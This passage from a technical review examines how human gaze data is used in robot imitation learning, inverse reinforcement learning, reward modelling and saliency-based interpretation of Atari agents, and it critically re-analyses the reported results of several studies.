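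The researchers attribute the results to where people looked. Gaze near the fork or the cup gives the policy useful information, whereas the gripper's position is already available from the robot's joints. This probably explains much of the failure with leader-follower gaze. If the predicted gaze stays on the gripper, the training images show the gripper clearly and obscure the fork, so the policy has little chance to learn where the fork is.

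The gaze measure doesn't explain all the results in the table. Neither the hand-held gripper nor the leader arm differed significantly from bare hands on that measure. Yet with gaze from the hand-held gripper, success at placing in familiar scenes was 31.3%, compared with 100% for natural gaze. In familiar scenes, the policy with gaze from the leader arm did worse than the policy without gaze, but it did better when there were distractors.

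Differences between the gaze predictors could explain some of this. The researchers suggest that gaze spread over several objects may be harder to predict. They also gave the predictors frames at different intervals because the demonstrations ran at different speeds, from every second frame for natural picking to every fifteenth for leader-follower placing. They do not report each predictor's accuracy, so a bad result could mean that people looked at the wrong things or that the predictor failed to learn where they looked.

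The best policy combined gaze from people using their bare hands with actions from leader-follower demonstrations. Its advantage therefore came from a general pattern of where people look when they pick up and place such objects, rather than from a record of where the operator looked during each demonstration. This suggests that anyone who already has robot recordings without gaze could collect natural gaze separately, at least for tasks that people can also do by hand.

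### Why teleoperation gaze helped in GazeAct

Pani and colleagues also recorded gaze during teleoperation, on a robot of the same ALOHA type, and found that using it in their method, GazeAct, improved average success by 10.5 points. This is compatible with the Toyota result because the two methods use gaze differently. The Toyota method obscures much of the image when the gaze point is wrong. GazeAct leaves the image intact and adds a weak loss, so the policy can still learn from the fork when the operator was watching the gripper. Making that loss much stronger hurt GazeAct's policy too.

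The operators' view of the task may matter too. In the Toyota study, people watched the distant arm directly, while GazeAct's operators worked from a screen and could switch to a wrist camera. In the wrist camera's close view, an object is near the gripper's fingers just before a grasp, so looking at the fingers and looking at the object may fall on almost the same image patches. Pani and colleagues do not report how often their operators watched the gripper, so it is hard to tell how much this overlap helped.

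The most useful next experiment would be to train policies with the same weak loss on natural gaze and on leader-follower gaze. If natural gaze did much better, it would be worth recording separately. If the two did about equally well, the main lesson of the Toyota study would be to avoid methods that remove the rest of the image.

### Separating targets from other looks

Gaze is most likely to reveal the target when a practised person uses their own hands and already knows which object they want. The eyes reach the object first, the hand follows within about a second, and the eyes leave at around the time of contact. Frequent switching between a robot's gripper and an object suggests the person is having trouble with the controls, especially if the gripper is far away or the equipment is new to them. A person who looks steadily at one place while their hand is busy elsewhere, such as at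 the water while their hand is on the tap, is more likely to be checking something than looking at the target.

When a person picks up an object, gaze often adds little to a finished recording. If the gripper closes on a fork, for example, a program can work backwards from that moment to find the target of the reach. Gaze identifies the target half a second sooner, which is useful for a robot that must help while the person is still moving. That lead matters less during training, when the whole recording is available, although gaze may still show more precisely which part of the object the person meant to grasp.

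Gaze could add more when the hand never touches the important object, such as the plate beside the ladle or an obstacle in the way. Looks at such objects are also the hardest to separate from distraction. One of the tea-makers looked out of the window while waiting for the water to warm up. A filter that kept only looks followed by contact would remove that look from the training data, but also any looks at the plate.

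## Inferring a demonstrator's goal from gaze

A robot may know that the plate was the target without knowing what the demonstrator wanted to do with it or how bad the alternatives would have been. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to infer both from people's behavior, and a few researchers have added gaze data because people tend to look at what matters to them. So far, their results are better evidence that gaze can identify an object than that it can identify a goal.

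### Why actions leave the reward open

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, but not all differences between them matter. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers a person who brings the same private reward to many tasks, each of which adds a known reward of its own. If two private rewards differ only by a constant, such as five extra points in every situation, they lead to the same best behaviour in every task, so there is no need to tell them apart. Any other difference changes the best behaviour in some possible task, but watching a single task is never enough to identify the right reward.

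The difference between the two ladle instructions matters because they specify different places once the bowl moves. The most direct remedy is to move the bowl and ask for another demonstration. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* similarly suggests having a vehicle's operator drive through several terrains. More demonstrations on the same table would not help, since several rewards typically fit even an infinite amount of data, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains.

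A different source of information can also remove some of the ambiguity, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). Gaze could be such a source, and because it comes with the first demonstration, nobody has to rearrange the table for a second one.

### Gaze as a prior on rewards

Saran and colleagues added gaze to Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which treats each possible reward $R$ as a hypothesis about the demonstrations $D$. The probability of a reward after seeing the demonstrations is proportional to $P(D \mid R)\,P(R)$. The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well the reward explains the actions:

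$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_{(s,a)\in D} \frac{e^{\,c\,Q_R^*(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\,c\,Q_R^*(s,b)}}$$

Here $Q_R^*(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting optimally afterward. The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions $b$, and $c$ determines how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. If one of two actions has a $Q_R^*$ higher by 1, the demonstrator picks it 73% of the time when $c = 1$ and 99% of the time when $c = 5$.

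The gap between the plate and the bowl is a good place for the ladle under both ladle instructions, so the likelihood is about the same for both. The choice between them therefore depends on the second factor, the prior $P(R)$, which gaze helps to set.

To define the prior, Saran and colleagues first gave the reward a simple form. Each object has five points, one at its centre and four around it, and each point $c_{ij}$ adds a smooth bump to the reward for placing the ladle at $x$:

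$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, e^{-\lVert x - c_{ij}\rVert^2/\sigma_i^2}$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ sets the height of the bump. For "right of the bowl", the two points on the bowl's right each have a weight of 0.5, and all other weights are zero. The sum of an object's five weights, $w_i$, represents how much that object matters.

The prior then penalises rewards whose weights contradict the time $f_i$ that the demonstrator spent fixating each object. The paper prints it as

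$$P(R \mid G) = -\sum_{i,j} I_{ij}\,\frac{f_i}{f_j}$$

where $G$ is the gaze data. The indicator $I_{ij}$ is 1 when the person looked at object $i$ for longer than object $j$ but the reward gives $i$ the smaller weight, and 0 otherwise.

This expression makes sense as a log score, with the prior proportional to $e$ raised to this number. It can't be a probability because it is never positive. A reward that agrees with the looking times scores 0, and one that contradicts them scores below 0 and becomes less likely.

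Suppose the demonstrator looked at the bowl for 3 seconds and the plate for 1. A reward based on the plate gives more weight to the object the demonstrator looked at less, so it gets a penalty of 3/1 = 3, while a reward based on the bowl gets none. If the two rewards are otherwise equally likely, the odds are $e^3$, or about 20 to 1, in favour of the bowl.

Those odds amount to 95% confidence, which is justified only if people who look at the bowl three times as long mean the bowl 95% of the time. Saran and colleagues did not check this, but a larger set of recordings like theirs could provide an estimate.

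The formula also gives odd results in some cases. It uses only the ratio of the times, so 0.3 seconds against 0.1 counts as much as 30 seconds against 10. If the times are 1.01 seconds and 1 second, the odds are already 2.7 to 1, and a tiny change in the times can reverse them. If the person never looks at the plate, the penalty is infinite. These problems would probably be worse with equipment that makes people watch the gripper. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* found this effect when one robot arm copied another. The demonstrator might then look only briefly at either object, and the ratio of two short times is easily distorted.

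### The ladle test

Saran and colleagues tested the method on five video demonstrations and five in which the person guided the robot's arm by hand. They treated the instruction as the demonstrator's true reward. They inferred a reward from where the ladle ended up, with and without the looking times, and used each inferred reward to place the ladle in 100 simulated arrangements of the bowl and plate. The policy loss is how much true reward the robot misses by following the inferred one.

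| Demonstrations | Bowl, no gaze | Bowl, with gaze | Plate, no gaze | Plate, with gaze | Reported average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 video | 0.678 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.021 | 67.4% |
| 5 hand-guided | 0.619 | 0.329 | 0.081 | 0.032 | 53.7% |
| 1 video | 0.486 | 0.098 | 0.184 | 0.120 | 57.3% |
| 1 hand-guided | 0.073 | 0.043 | 0.666 | 0.225 | 53.6% |

The headline 67.4% reduction is the average of a 93% reduction for the bowl and a 42% reduction for the plate, where the loss was already close to zero. Adding the losses for the two instructions is more informative. Without gaze, the total is between 0.67 and 0.74 in every row, so five demonstrations were no better than one. The method seems to have chosen one object more or less arbitrarily, which made it right for one instruction and wrong for the other. It favoured the plate with five video demonstrations and the bowl with one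 hand-guided demonstration.

Gaze lowered this total loss by 91% with five video demonstrations and by 48% with five hand-guided ones. That difference fits other evidence that people's gaze is easier to interpret when they use their own hands. But with gaze, the total loss was higher for five hand-guided demonstrations (0.36) than for one (0.27), a sign that the results are noisy.

Saran and colleagues used only five of their demonstrations of each type in this test and did not explain how they chose them. The 100 simulated tables show how well an inferred reward carries over to new arrangements, but the results all depend on the gaze of the same few people, which the instructions may have influenced.

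A much simpler rule, picking whichever object the person looked at longer, might have worked as well. The robot only had to use gaze to choose between two objects, so this rule would give the same result as the prior. The Bayesian version would be more useful with many objects, or when movement and gaze suggest different goals and the robot has to weigh one against the other.

### What looking time leaves open

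Gaze does not show which side of the bowl the ladle belongs on. The prior uses only the sum of the bowl's five weights, so "left of the bowl" and "right of the bowl" get the same score. In this test the movement shows the side, because the ladle ended up on the right.

The learner also has to tell from the movement whether the side matters at all. Someone who wants the ladle anywhere near the bowl might put it on the right by chance. Chance becomes an unlikely explanation if they put it there in five out of five demonstrations, but their looking times would not help to rule it out.

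Gaze also does not show why the ladle belongs there. One person may put it to the right of the bowl so a right-handed guest can reach it while serving. Another may put it there because that part of the table has a mat to catch drips. If someone moves the bowl, the first person would want the ladle to move with it, while the second would want it to stay on the mat. Both may have looked at the bowl equally long because they needed to avoid hitting it. The method also could not represent the second person's reward, because the mat is not on its list of objects.

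In *Predicting Goal-directed Human Attention Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied people searching photographs for a given kind of object. From eye movements alone, they inferred a reward describing which places were worth checking at each point in the search. This predicted people's fixations better than the methods they compared it with. However, the model was given the target and predicted where people would look, while a robot watching a demonstration has to infer the person's goal from where they look.

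### Gaze and a learned reward for Atari

Saran, Short and colleagues tried gaze with a reward-learning method that can handle video games. T-REX, short for Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation, learns from recordings that someone has ranked from worst to best. A neural network gives each frame a reward $\hat r(s)$, and training compares short snippets from two recordings. If snippet $\tau_j$ comes from the better recording and $\tau_i$ from the worse one, the network should give $\tau_j$ the higher total. The loss for the pair is

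$$-\ln \frac{e^{\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}}{e^{\sum_{s\in\tau_i}\hat r(s)} + e^{\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}}$$

If the totals are 5 for the better snippet and 3 for the worse one, the loss is 0.13, compared with 2.13 if they are reversed. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent then learns to play by maximizing the learned reward. Because this reward can rise beyond anything in the recordings, the agent may play better than the people who made them.

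Saran, Short and colleagues added the coverage-based gaze loss (CGL) to this network and applied it to every frame of both snippets. With 30 minutes of data per game, they reported an average improvement of 390.4% (standard error 203.5) over T-REX without gaze. CGL raised the score on 15 of 20 games and lowered it on Ms. Pac-Man, while both agents scored zero on the other four. With 300 minutes, the average improvement was 373.6% (standard error 206.5), and CGL again did better on 15 games.

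The standard errors are so large because a few games dominate the averages. In Frostbite, the score rose from 1 point to 37, which counts as a gain of 3,567%. Both scores are very low, since plain behavioural cloning scored 1,628 with half as much data. Without Frostbite, the average gain with 30 minutes of data falls to about 177%. The median gain is 71% with 30 minutes of data and 36% with 300 minutes.

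The count of 15 games is weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason as in behavioural cloning. The researchers tried nine weights for the gaze loss against a single version of plain T-REX. If they kept the best of the nine results for each game, CGL would win at least 15 of the 16 untied games about half the time even if gaze made no difference. The Breakout result is more convincing. The score rose from 46 to 387 with the smaller amount of data and from 53 to 438 with the larger, and luck seems unlikely to produce such a large gain twice.

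Even if the whole improvement is real, it does not show that gaze reveals goals. Saran, Short and colleagues ranked the snippets by the true game score of the recordings they came from, so the score defined good play and gaze did not have to. The gaze loss also treats better and worse snippets the same way. Reversing every ranking would train the network to reward bad play, but it would not change the target for the network's attention.

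A more likely explanation is that gaze improved the network's features. In Breakout, a network that tracks the ball is more likely to learn what makes one snippet better than another. CGL helped in the same way in behavioural cloning, where the agent did not infer a reward. The gaze maps came from a predictor that received only game frames, so they could not have reflected differences between two players' goals on the same screen.

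Researchers could test whether gaze reveals goals in these games by asking some players to score as many points as possible and others to stay alive as long as possible. They would then withhold the scores and instructions from the learning method and check whether recorded gaze helped it distinguish the two groups when the players acted similarly.

### Predicted gaze in reward models for text

Newer research on gaze in reward learning mostly concerns language models. Developers often train these with a reward model, a network that scores responses to prompts. It learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the one they prefer, and its loss has the same form as T-REX's. GazeReward (López-Cardona et al., 2025) also gives the reward model an estimate of how long a reader would look at each word.

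People take in some text around the word they are looking at, especially to its right. In *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore spread each word's estimated reading time over its neighbours. The model learned during training how far to spread it in each direction. On one dataset, the model's accuracy at predicting which response people preferred rose from 69.2% to 74.8%, averaged over six training runs. Spreading the times equally to the left and right gave 74.2%, so most of the gain came without treating the two directions differently.

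The comparison does not show the benefit of gaze itself, because the model that scored 69.2% already used the estimated reading times. A separate network estimated these times from the text, and nobody tracked the eyes of the people who chose between the responses. Two people who read the same pair and preferred different responses would therefore get identical gaze features. The features may help the reward model find the important words, but they hold no information about what a particular person valued.

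### The predicted intention in GazeVLA

*GazeVLA*, published in April 2026, goes furthest in equating gaze with intention. Its model first predicts where a person doing the task would look, then chooses the robot's movements with that point as an extra input. If $o$ is the camera image, $l$ the written instruction, $s$ the state of the robot's arms, $i$ the gaze point and $a$ the next movements, the policy has two steps:

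$$\pi(a, i \mid s, o, l) = \pi(i \mid o, l)\;\pi(a \mid i, s, o, l)$$

The model learned the link between gaze and movement from 13 existing collections of first-person video, totaling more than 150 million frames. It then trained on a smaller number of new human demonstrations of the robot's tasks, recorded with gaze data, and on robot recordings without gaze data. The researchers asked the human demonstrators to move like a robot and to focus on the objects that mattered, so their gaze was partly a deliberate signal.

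On a pick-and-place task, the full model succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 16 for a version trained on the same data without the gaze step. With new positions, objects or backgrounds, the full model succeeded in 20 of 30 trials and the other version in 16. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, although the full model did better each time.

In the most interesting test, the robot put four pieces of fruit into a basket. As it worked, the researchers moved the predicted gaze point from one fruit to another, and the robot picked up the fruit they had chosen. This is good evidence that the model uses the gaze point to select its target. Many claims about attention in neural networks have not been tested this way, by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the action changes.

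But the intention in this test comes from the model or the experimenter, not from a demonstrator. Before the edit, the point is the model's prediction of where to act next. The model bases it only on the image and the instruction, so it can't reflect a wish that the person left unspoken. After the edit, the experimenter chooses the point. The test shows only which object the robot will pick up, although the paper describes its approach as moving from what people do to why they do it.

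The researchers also compared different sources for the point on the same task:

| Source of the gaze point | Success |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction | 65% |
| Live gaze of a person wearing glasses | 65% |
| A vision-language model that marks relevant objects | 50% |
| None | 40% |
| Random points | 25% |

The researchers attribute human gaze's 15-point advantage over marked objects to people looking ahead of their actions. This is plausible, but even with 40 trials per source, as in their main experiments, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six. The result without a gaze point is also hard to interpret, because the researchers switched off part of a model that had learned to rely on that part.

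Live gaze did no better than the prediction, perhaps because this task had no hidden goal. All four fruits had to go into the basket, in any order. Live gaze should be more useful when the instruction is "pass me a fruit" and only the person knows which one they want.

When the instruction named the fruit on the left but the gaze point was on the fruit on the right, performance dropped significantly. The researchers say that a policy that follows the gaze point closely is also more easily misled when the point is wrong, and that they can adjust this trade-off through the weights in the training loss. For a robot serving a person, the right balance depends on how often that person's gaze is a better guide than their words.

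### Choosing from a list of possible targets

Research on remote control of robots avoids much of the ambiguity by listing the possible goals in advance. Aronson and Admoni (2022), in *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, describe a standard version that is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Each listed goal has a predefined cost function, and the program assumes that the operator is roughly minimising one of these functions and infers which one. The listed goals are usually objects to pick up, so these systems mostly infer targets, even though the papers call them goals.

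Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, published a recent example in October. Twenty people used a game controller to steer a robot arm towards items in a box while an eye tracker on the monitor recorded their gaze. The program began by giving each of the six items a probability of 1/6, then kept updating its belief $b$ in each item $g$. Leaving out a smoothing step, the rule is

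$$b_{\text{new}}(g) \propto b_{\text{old}}(g)\; P(\text{steering} \mid g)\; P(\text{gaze} \mid g)$$

For each possible target $g$, the program multiplies the previous probability that $g$ is the target by how likely the observed steering and gaze would be if it were, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a person is four times as likely to look at an item when it is the target as when another item is. Based on gaze alone, three separate looks at the same item would raise its probability from 17% to 44%, then 76%, then 93%. As the program's confidence increases, the robot takes over more of the movement.

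The program reached 90% confidence in an item after 2.6 seconds on average. People retrieved each item in 4.4 seconds, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds with two rival systems. Genua and colleagues left a comparison with steering alone for future work, so it is unknown how much gaze contributed. The faster rival already had the correct item as its target, but it helped only once the gripper was close. Much of the improvement may therefore come from helping earlier.

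They also report how quickly the program became confident but not how often it was right. The rule treats each observation as new evidence, so if it updates several times during one long look, it counts that look several times. This can produce high confidence from very little information.

In an earlier paper, *Inferring Goals with Gaze during Teleoperated Manipulation*, Aronson, Almutlak and Admoni used recordings of people steering a robot arm to spear one of three marshmallows. Only 16% of fixations were on a marshmallow, and in 10% of trials the person never appeared to look at the one they wanted. For each marshmallow, the researchers trained a model of the order and length of looks in trials where the operator had chosen it. This approach learns from data how gaze differs between targets, whereas the prior in the ladle experiment is an assumption about that difference.

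| Method | Correct marshmallow (chance 33%) |
|---|---|
| Joystick | 53.1% |
| Number of looks at each marshmallow | 57.8% |
| Sequence of looks | 67.1% |
| Sequence of looks, people not in the training data | 59.4% |

Gaze did better than the joystick, but with only 64 trials the differences are uncertain. For new people, the sequence model was right in one more trial than the simple count, which needs no training. The sequence model was also overconfident. The median probability it gave to the correct marshmallow was 99.1%, but the mean was 64.3%, which suggests that it often gave nearly all the probability to a wrong one.

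Aronson and Admoni later tested gaze while the robot was helping. People steered an arm towards one of two cups with a joystick that controlled only two directions of movement at a time. Trials were faster when gaze identified the cup early and the program combined gaze with the joystick signal. Help based on gaze alone worked badly, partly because many trials never produced enough gaze information to identify the cup.

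Their analysis explains when gaze is useful. If both cups are straight ahead, the robot should move forward either way, so it does not need to know which one the person wants. Once the person steers towards one cup, the robot can infer the goal from the joystick. Gaze helps in between, when the robot could already be moving diagonally towards the intended cup but the person's joystick is still in the mode that moves the robot forward. The ladle case is similar because the demonstrated movement fits both instructions, but the robot will later need to act differently under each.

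A fixed list makes the problem manageable, but the program can't account for a goal that isn't on it. If an operator wants to push the box aside, the six probabilities will still add up to 1, and the robot may start moving towards an item. The list also leaves out what the item is for. *I See What You Want* (2026) points out that the same action can serve different goals, so its system predicts the current action and the wider task together, using the visual history of the operation instead of gaze.

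The marshmallow experiment had an advantage over most of the others because the operators said which marshmallow they wanted before they began. A similar experiment could test goals by asking people to choose privately between drinking from a cup and washing it, then recording only the reach and the grasp. If gaze during those few seconds predicted the choice better than hand movement did, gaze would be evidence about the goal and not just the target.

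## Using human gaze to interpret an agent's decisions

Human gaze can also help a developer inspect a trained agent. The developer makes a saliency map, which estimates how much each part of the image affects the agent's output, and compares it with where people look in the same situation. A mismatch may mean that the agent relies on the wrong cue or ignores something important. This works even if the agent wasn't trained on gaze data.

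### Perturbation saliency

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make a saliency map by blurring one small patch of a game frame at a time and measuring how far the network's output moves. For a frame $I$ and a patch centred on $(i,j)$, the altered frame is

$$\Phi(I,i,j) = I \odot (1-M_{ij}) + A \odot M_{ij}$$

Here $A$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and $M_{ij}$ is a Gaussian that peaks at the centre of the patch, so the result is the original frame with one smudge. Let $z(I)$ be the scores that the network gives to the possible actions, before a softmax turns them into probabilities. The saliency of the patch is

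$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z(I) - z(\Phi(I,i,j)) \rVert^2$$

They repeat this for every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 altered copies of an 80 × 80 frame.

Suppose the scores for three actions are (2, 1, 0), and blurring the ball changes them to (1, 1, 1). The ball's saliency is then 1. If blurring the bricks changes the scores to (3, 2, 1), the bricks get a higher saliency of 1.5. But the probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, so the agent would act as before. A bright spot on the map therefore shows that the network responded to a region, but not necessarily that the region affected the action. A dark spot can also mislead, because if two parts of the screen carry the same information, blurring either one alone may change very little.

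Greydanus and colleagues tested whether the saliency method could find a cue they had planted. They trained agents to copy an expert agent and added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame that showed the action the expert would take. Control agents received random hint pixels. Both groups scored at least as well as the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The two groups' saliency maps differed clearly in all three games tested, so the method can at least expose a strong cue in a fixed place.

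### Comparing agents with human players

In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used perturbation saliency to compare the attention of agents and people. They trained 540 agents on six Atari games (Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man, Montezuma's Revenge and Seaquest) using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and no gaze data. For each setting, they trained five agents that differed only in their random seed. The five agents' saliency maps were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.924, so the researchers averaged them.

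They compared the maps on 100 frames per game from a trained agent's play. No person had looked at those frames, so the human gaze maps came from a predictor trained on Atari-HEAD.

Guo and colleagues used two measures of similarity between the human and agent maps. Pearson's correlation penalises an agent equally for attending where people do not look and for missing places where they do. They included the KL divergence from the human map to the agent's map to allow for covert attention. It mainly penalises the misses, as the coverage-based gaze loss (CGL) does.

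The average correlation between the agents' attention and human gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 afterwards. It was above zero before training because even an untrained network responds to conspicuous objects. The gaze predictor's correlation with recorded gaze was only 0.562, so a value near 1 was not realistic for the agents. Still, 0.320 leaves a large difference between agents and people, partly because the agents typically attended to more of the screen.

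Similarity to human gaze also rose and fell with the game score. Across ten points in training, the correlation between the two averaged 0.813, or 0.790 when similarity was measured with KL divergence. These averages cover five games, because the agents never scored in Montezuma's Revenge.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anything else that grows steadily during training would also correlate with the score. Guo and colleagues ran the same analysis with a map of movement in place of gaze. The average correlation was much lower than for gaze, at 0.404, but it was nearly as high in Breakout (0.641 against 0.664) and Ms. Pac-Man (0.819 against 0.910).

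The link was also weaker when they used frames from human play and the fixations recorded on them. The share of fixated points that received above-average attention from the agent had an average correlation with the score of about 0.50 over the five games. In Frostbite the correlation was −0.46, which was not statistically significant. When KL divergence was the measure, the average correlation was 0.68.

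Their comparison of trained agents from four other reinforcement learning algorithms and two evolutionary ones is more convincing because it does not follow agents through training. The correlation between game score and similarity to human gaze averaged 0.631 over five games, ranging from 0.298 in Frostbite, which was not significant, to 0.927 in Ms. Pac-Man. Better players seem to attend more like people in most of these games. This does not show that making an agent attend like a person will improve its play, which experiments with gaze losses would have to test.

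### The effect of planning further ahead

A reinforcement learning agent's discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much it values later rewards. A reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its full value. A reward 50 steps away therefore counts for 0.5% of its full value when $\gamma = 0.9$, 61% when $\gamma = 0.99$ and 99.5% when $\gamma = 0.9999$.

Guo and colleagues compared agents trained with seven discount factors and found that attention was most human-like overall at 0.9. In Breakout, agents trained at 0.9 attended mostly to the ball, those at 0.9999 to the number of lives left, and those at the usual setting of 0.99 to both. In Seaquest, agents trained at 0.9 attended to an approaching enemy, while agents with higher values attended to the oxygen bar. The 0.9 agents also scored 15% more than the 0.99 agents in Seaquest and 18% more in Ms. Pac-Man. However, the most human-like value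 varied by game, from about 0.5 in Seaquest to 0.99 in Montezuma's Revenge.

The researchers suggest that people remember slow-changing values such as the oxygen level and check them only occasionally, so gaze maps rarely include them. It is still reasonable for an agent to attend to the oxygen bar, because the player loses a life when the oxygen runs out. A less human-like map may only mean that the agent gives more weight to the distant future.

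### Bad perception or bad policy

Guo and colleagues also used gaze to investigate why agents fail. For every game except Freeway, which the agents played almost perfectly, they took 100 frames from just before the agent lost a life. If the agent's map was less like human gaze in these frames than in ordinary ones, they concluded that the agent had missed something important ("bad perception"). If it was more like human gaze, they concluded that the agent had attended to the right things but chosen the wrong action ("bad policy").

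By this test, the problem in Montezuma's Revenge was perception. In one frame, the agent attended to the bottom of a ladder instead of its own character and a nearby enemy. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the problem was policy. The Ms. Pac-Man agent attended to Pac-Man and the ghost, as a person would, and then ran into the ghost. Breakout had examples of both. In some frames the agent ignored the ball, and in others it attended to the ball but missed it when it could still have saved it.

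The danger could explain the result in Ms. Pac-Man. When a ghost is right beside Pac-Man, most of what matters is in one small area, so the two maps will probably overlap more whatever the agent does next. Guo and colleagues suspect a similar cause in late-game frames that the agents had never reached, where similarity also rose in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. A fairer comparison would set the failures against equally dangerous moments that the agent survived.

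The agents never scored in Montezuma's Revenge, so they had almost nothing from which to learn which objects mattered. Guo and colleagues conclude that the game is perceptually harder for the agents, but the agents may have ignored the enemy because rewards were too rare, not because the enemy was hard to recognise.

An experimenter could check either diagnosis by moving the enemy and running the agent again. If the agent chooses the same action wherever the enemy is, it is ignoring the enemy. If its choice changes but is still bad, the fault is more likely in the policy.

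### Covert attention and memory

Gaze, which all these comparisons use as the reference for what matters, leaves out whatever people remember or notice at the edge of vision. Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to recover this missing attention from players' actions. They trained one network to hide most of the image features and another to predict the player's next action from the rest. The features left visible should be the ones that mattered to the player.

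They applied the method to human play from six Atari-HEAD games and to play by trained agents. For comparison, they trained a network to predict where players had looked over the previous three seconds, with more weight on recent looks. The maps from human play overlapped with this gaze map 3.26 times as much as expected by chance, and those from the agents' play 2.49 times as much. Human actions were also easier to predict from a few features than the agents' actions were, which fits Guo and colleagues' finding that agents attend more widely.

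With 16% of the features visible, the action-based maps predicted human actions significantly better than the gaze-based ones, partly because Krauss and Yairi trained the action-based maps to do so. In the driving game Enduro, the predicted gaze was mostly on the distant road, while the action-based map also included the player's own car. Krauss and Yairi think this difference is probably due to covert attention or memory, since a player can keep track of the car without looking at it.

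But the copycat problem is another possible explanation. The network receives four frames at once, so it can infer the last action from the car's movement and use that to predict the next one, even if the player paid no attention to the car. Learning to predict actions is therefore not enough to distinguish what influenced the player's choice from what merely accompanied it.

Krauss and Yairi also trained reinforcement learning agents that received only the features each kind of map selected. Over three training runs per game, agents with the action-based maps did slightly better on average than agents with no mask. Agents with the gaze-based maps did badly in all six games, evidently because gaze over three seconds leaves out things an agent needs.

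A gaze map also loses the order in which people look at things. In *CR-Eyes*, Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that has to choose where to look while it plays. It sees one of 25 sections of the screen at a time, remembers the last four, and is penalized for pausing the game or making large eye movements. They report that its overall gaze map was close to that of human players early in the game, but its sequence of looks was not. In one scene from Asterix, the agent's character was in the top left corner while the agent looked at an empty area on the right.

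One study concludes that saliency maps can hide fundamentally different ways of sampling a scene. Two players can produce similar maps while using the information quite differently. Some of the difference in sampling probably comes from the agent's lack of peripheral vision, which forces it to look directly at everything it needs.

### From a saliency map to an explanation

Saliency maps can lead people to explain more than the maps show. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three had further experimental evidence. They recommend stating each claim in a falsifiable form: a certain object is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise something about it, which leads to a certain behaviour. An experimenter can then change the game to test the claim.

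They distinguish three kinds of change:

| Change | What it alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | The pixels but not the game | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | The game, but not the concept the claim is about | Reflecting the scene |
| Fat-hand | The game and, unintentionally, that concept as well | Moving the player somewhere else |

Blurring a patch can distort the image into one that would never occur in the game, and the network's response to it may be weak evidence of how it normally decides. Testing a claim about what the agent recognises usually requires a semantics-preserving change.

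Atrey and colleagues tested whether a saliency map supports the popular idea that agents playing Breakout learn to aim the ball through gaps in the wall of bricks. A gap was highly salient in the map. When they moved the bricks sideways, leaving the gap intact, it became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. If the agent recognised gaps as such, the gap should have stayed about as salient. They measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball, so the result undermines the map as evidence of aiming, but the agent may still have aimed at gaps.

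They also tested an agent on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. They tried resetting the score, randomising it, fixing it and making it count down. All four changes affected how many points the agent earned, often because it died early, but the score's saliency stayed much the same. The saliency map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but not how the agent used it or which changes would do the most harm.

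A third test shows how easily people see patterns in these maps. While watching the game Amidar, the researchers thought that enemies became more salient as they approached the player. They measured this, then moved the enemies closer and further away, and found almost no relationship between distance and salience.

Saliency can still point to a real weakness if someone follows it up with an experiment. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) compared four algorithms on Breakout. Agents trained with PPO and QR-DQN both scored around 400 points, but the PPO agents gave about 20% of their attention to the bricks, while the QR-DQN agents gave them 60%. When the colour of the bricks changed, the QR-DQN agents failed almost completely and the PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the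 wall above the bricks, which had received little attention, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

Human gaze might have helped find this weakness, since the predicted gaze in Guo and colleagues' Breakout example was on the ball and the paddle. But changing the bricks' colour was what proved that the QR-DQN agents depended on it.

### Whether the maps help people predict an agent

If saliency maps explain an agent, people who see them should be better at predicting what it will do. Experiments have found little sign of this.

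In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) showed 40 people clips of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man and asked them to predict its next move. Half also saw three screenshots from the clip, and the other half saw three maps of how much each object affected the agent's estimate of future reward. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, which was not a significant difference. Without screenshots, however, the map group had less information about the maze and what the objects were.

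The maps seemed to help when the agent did something a person would not. In one clip, 75% of the people shown screenshots thought Pac-Man would go left towards a cherry. Of those shown maps, 60% correctly predicted that it would keep going down towards ordinary pellets.

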